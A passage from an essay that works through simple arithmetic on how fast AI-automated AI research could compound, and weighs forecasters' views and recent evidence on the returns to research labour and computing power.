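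This estimate can support either side. Cotra emphasises that AI has already doubled the pace and that the gains could compound very quickly. A sceptic could reply that ten times the labour produced only twice the progress. Both would be describing the same returns but disagreeing about whether they are enough to keep progress accelerating.

How fast an AI improves can depend heavily on how much more research each doubling in capability takes than the last. As a simplified case, suppose an AI becomes twice as capable in four months, and each doubling in capability also doubles the useful research it does per month. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second will take three months and the third a little over two. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, will take about 15 months in all. If each takes three times as much instead, the second will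 take six months, the third nine, and all ten about 38 years. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from the AI's progress in the first four months, because it would be the same in both.

A shortage of computers would change the result again. On Cotra's square-root assumption, doubling the AI's labour would make research only about 1.4 times as fast. Even if each doubling took just 1.5 times as much research as the last, each would then take about 6% longer than the one before, and ten doublings would take nearly four and a half years. Yudkowsky's k was meant to capture this change in speed from one doubling to the next, and Patel and Erdil can disagree about it without using the phrase "recursive self-improvement".

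Patel expects good returns mainly because of what happened in mathematics. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best, where persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields help and results can be checked. He acknowledges Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence yet of AI asking powerful new questions, but argues that this matters less in AI research, where companies mostly want to know whether a method works. The comparison is imperfect, because an AI can check many proofs without waiting for an expensive training run.

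Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, offers some evidence for the slower view. He compares the length of real research tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time with the length projected from benchmarks. The projections are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's, and the gap is growing. This weakens forecasts that assume AI can already do long research projects because it does well on benchmarks. It doesn't directly measure returns, however, because even an AI that manages only short tasks could greatly speed up its successor's development.

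To measure the returns, we would need to compare what goes into several generations of models with how much better each one is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) separates inputs, such as the use of agents, from outputs, such as experiments and an index of model capabilities. If another tenfold increase in research labour doubled the pace of progress again without a matching increase in computing power, Erdil would have good reason to raise his 20%. Patel would have good reason to move his date later if it sped up progress by only a tenth. The companies have much of the data needed to check this, but outsiders can see only what they publish.
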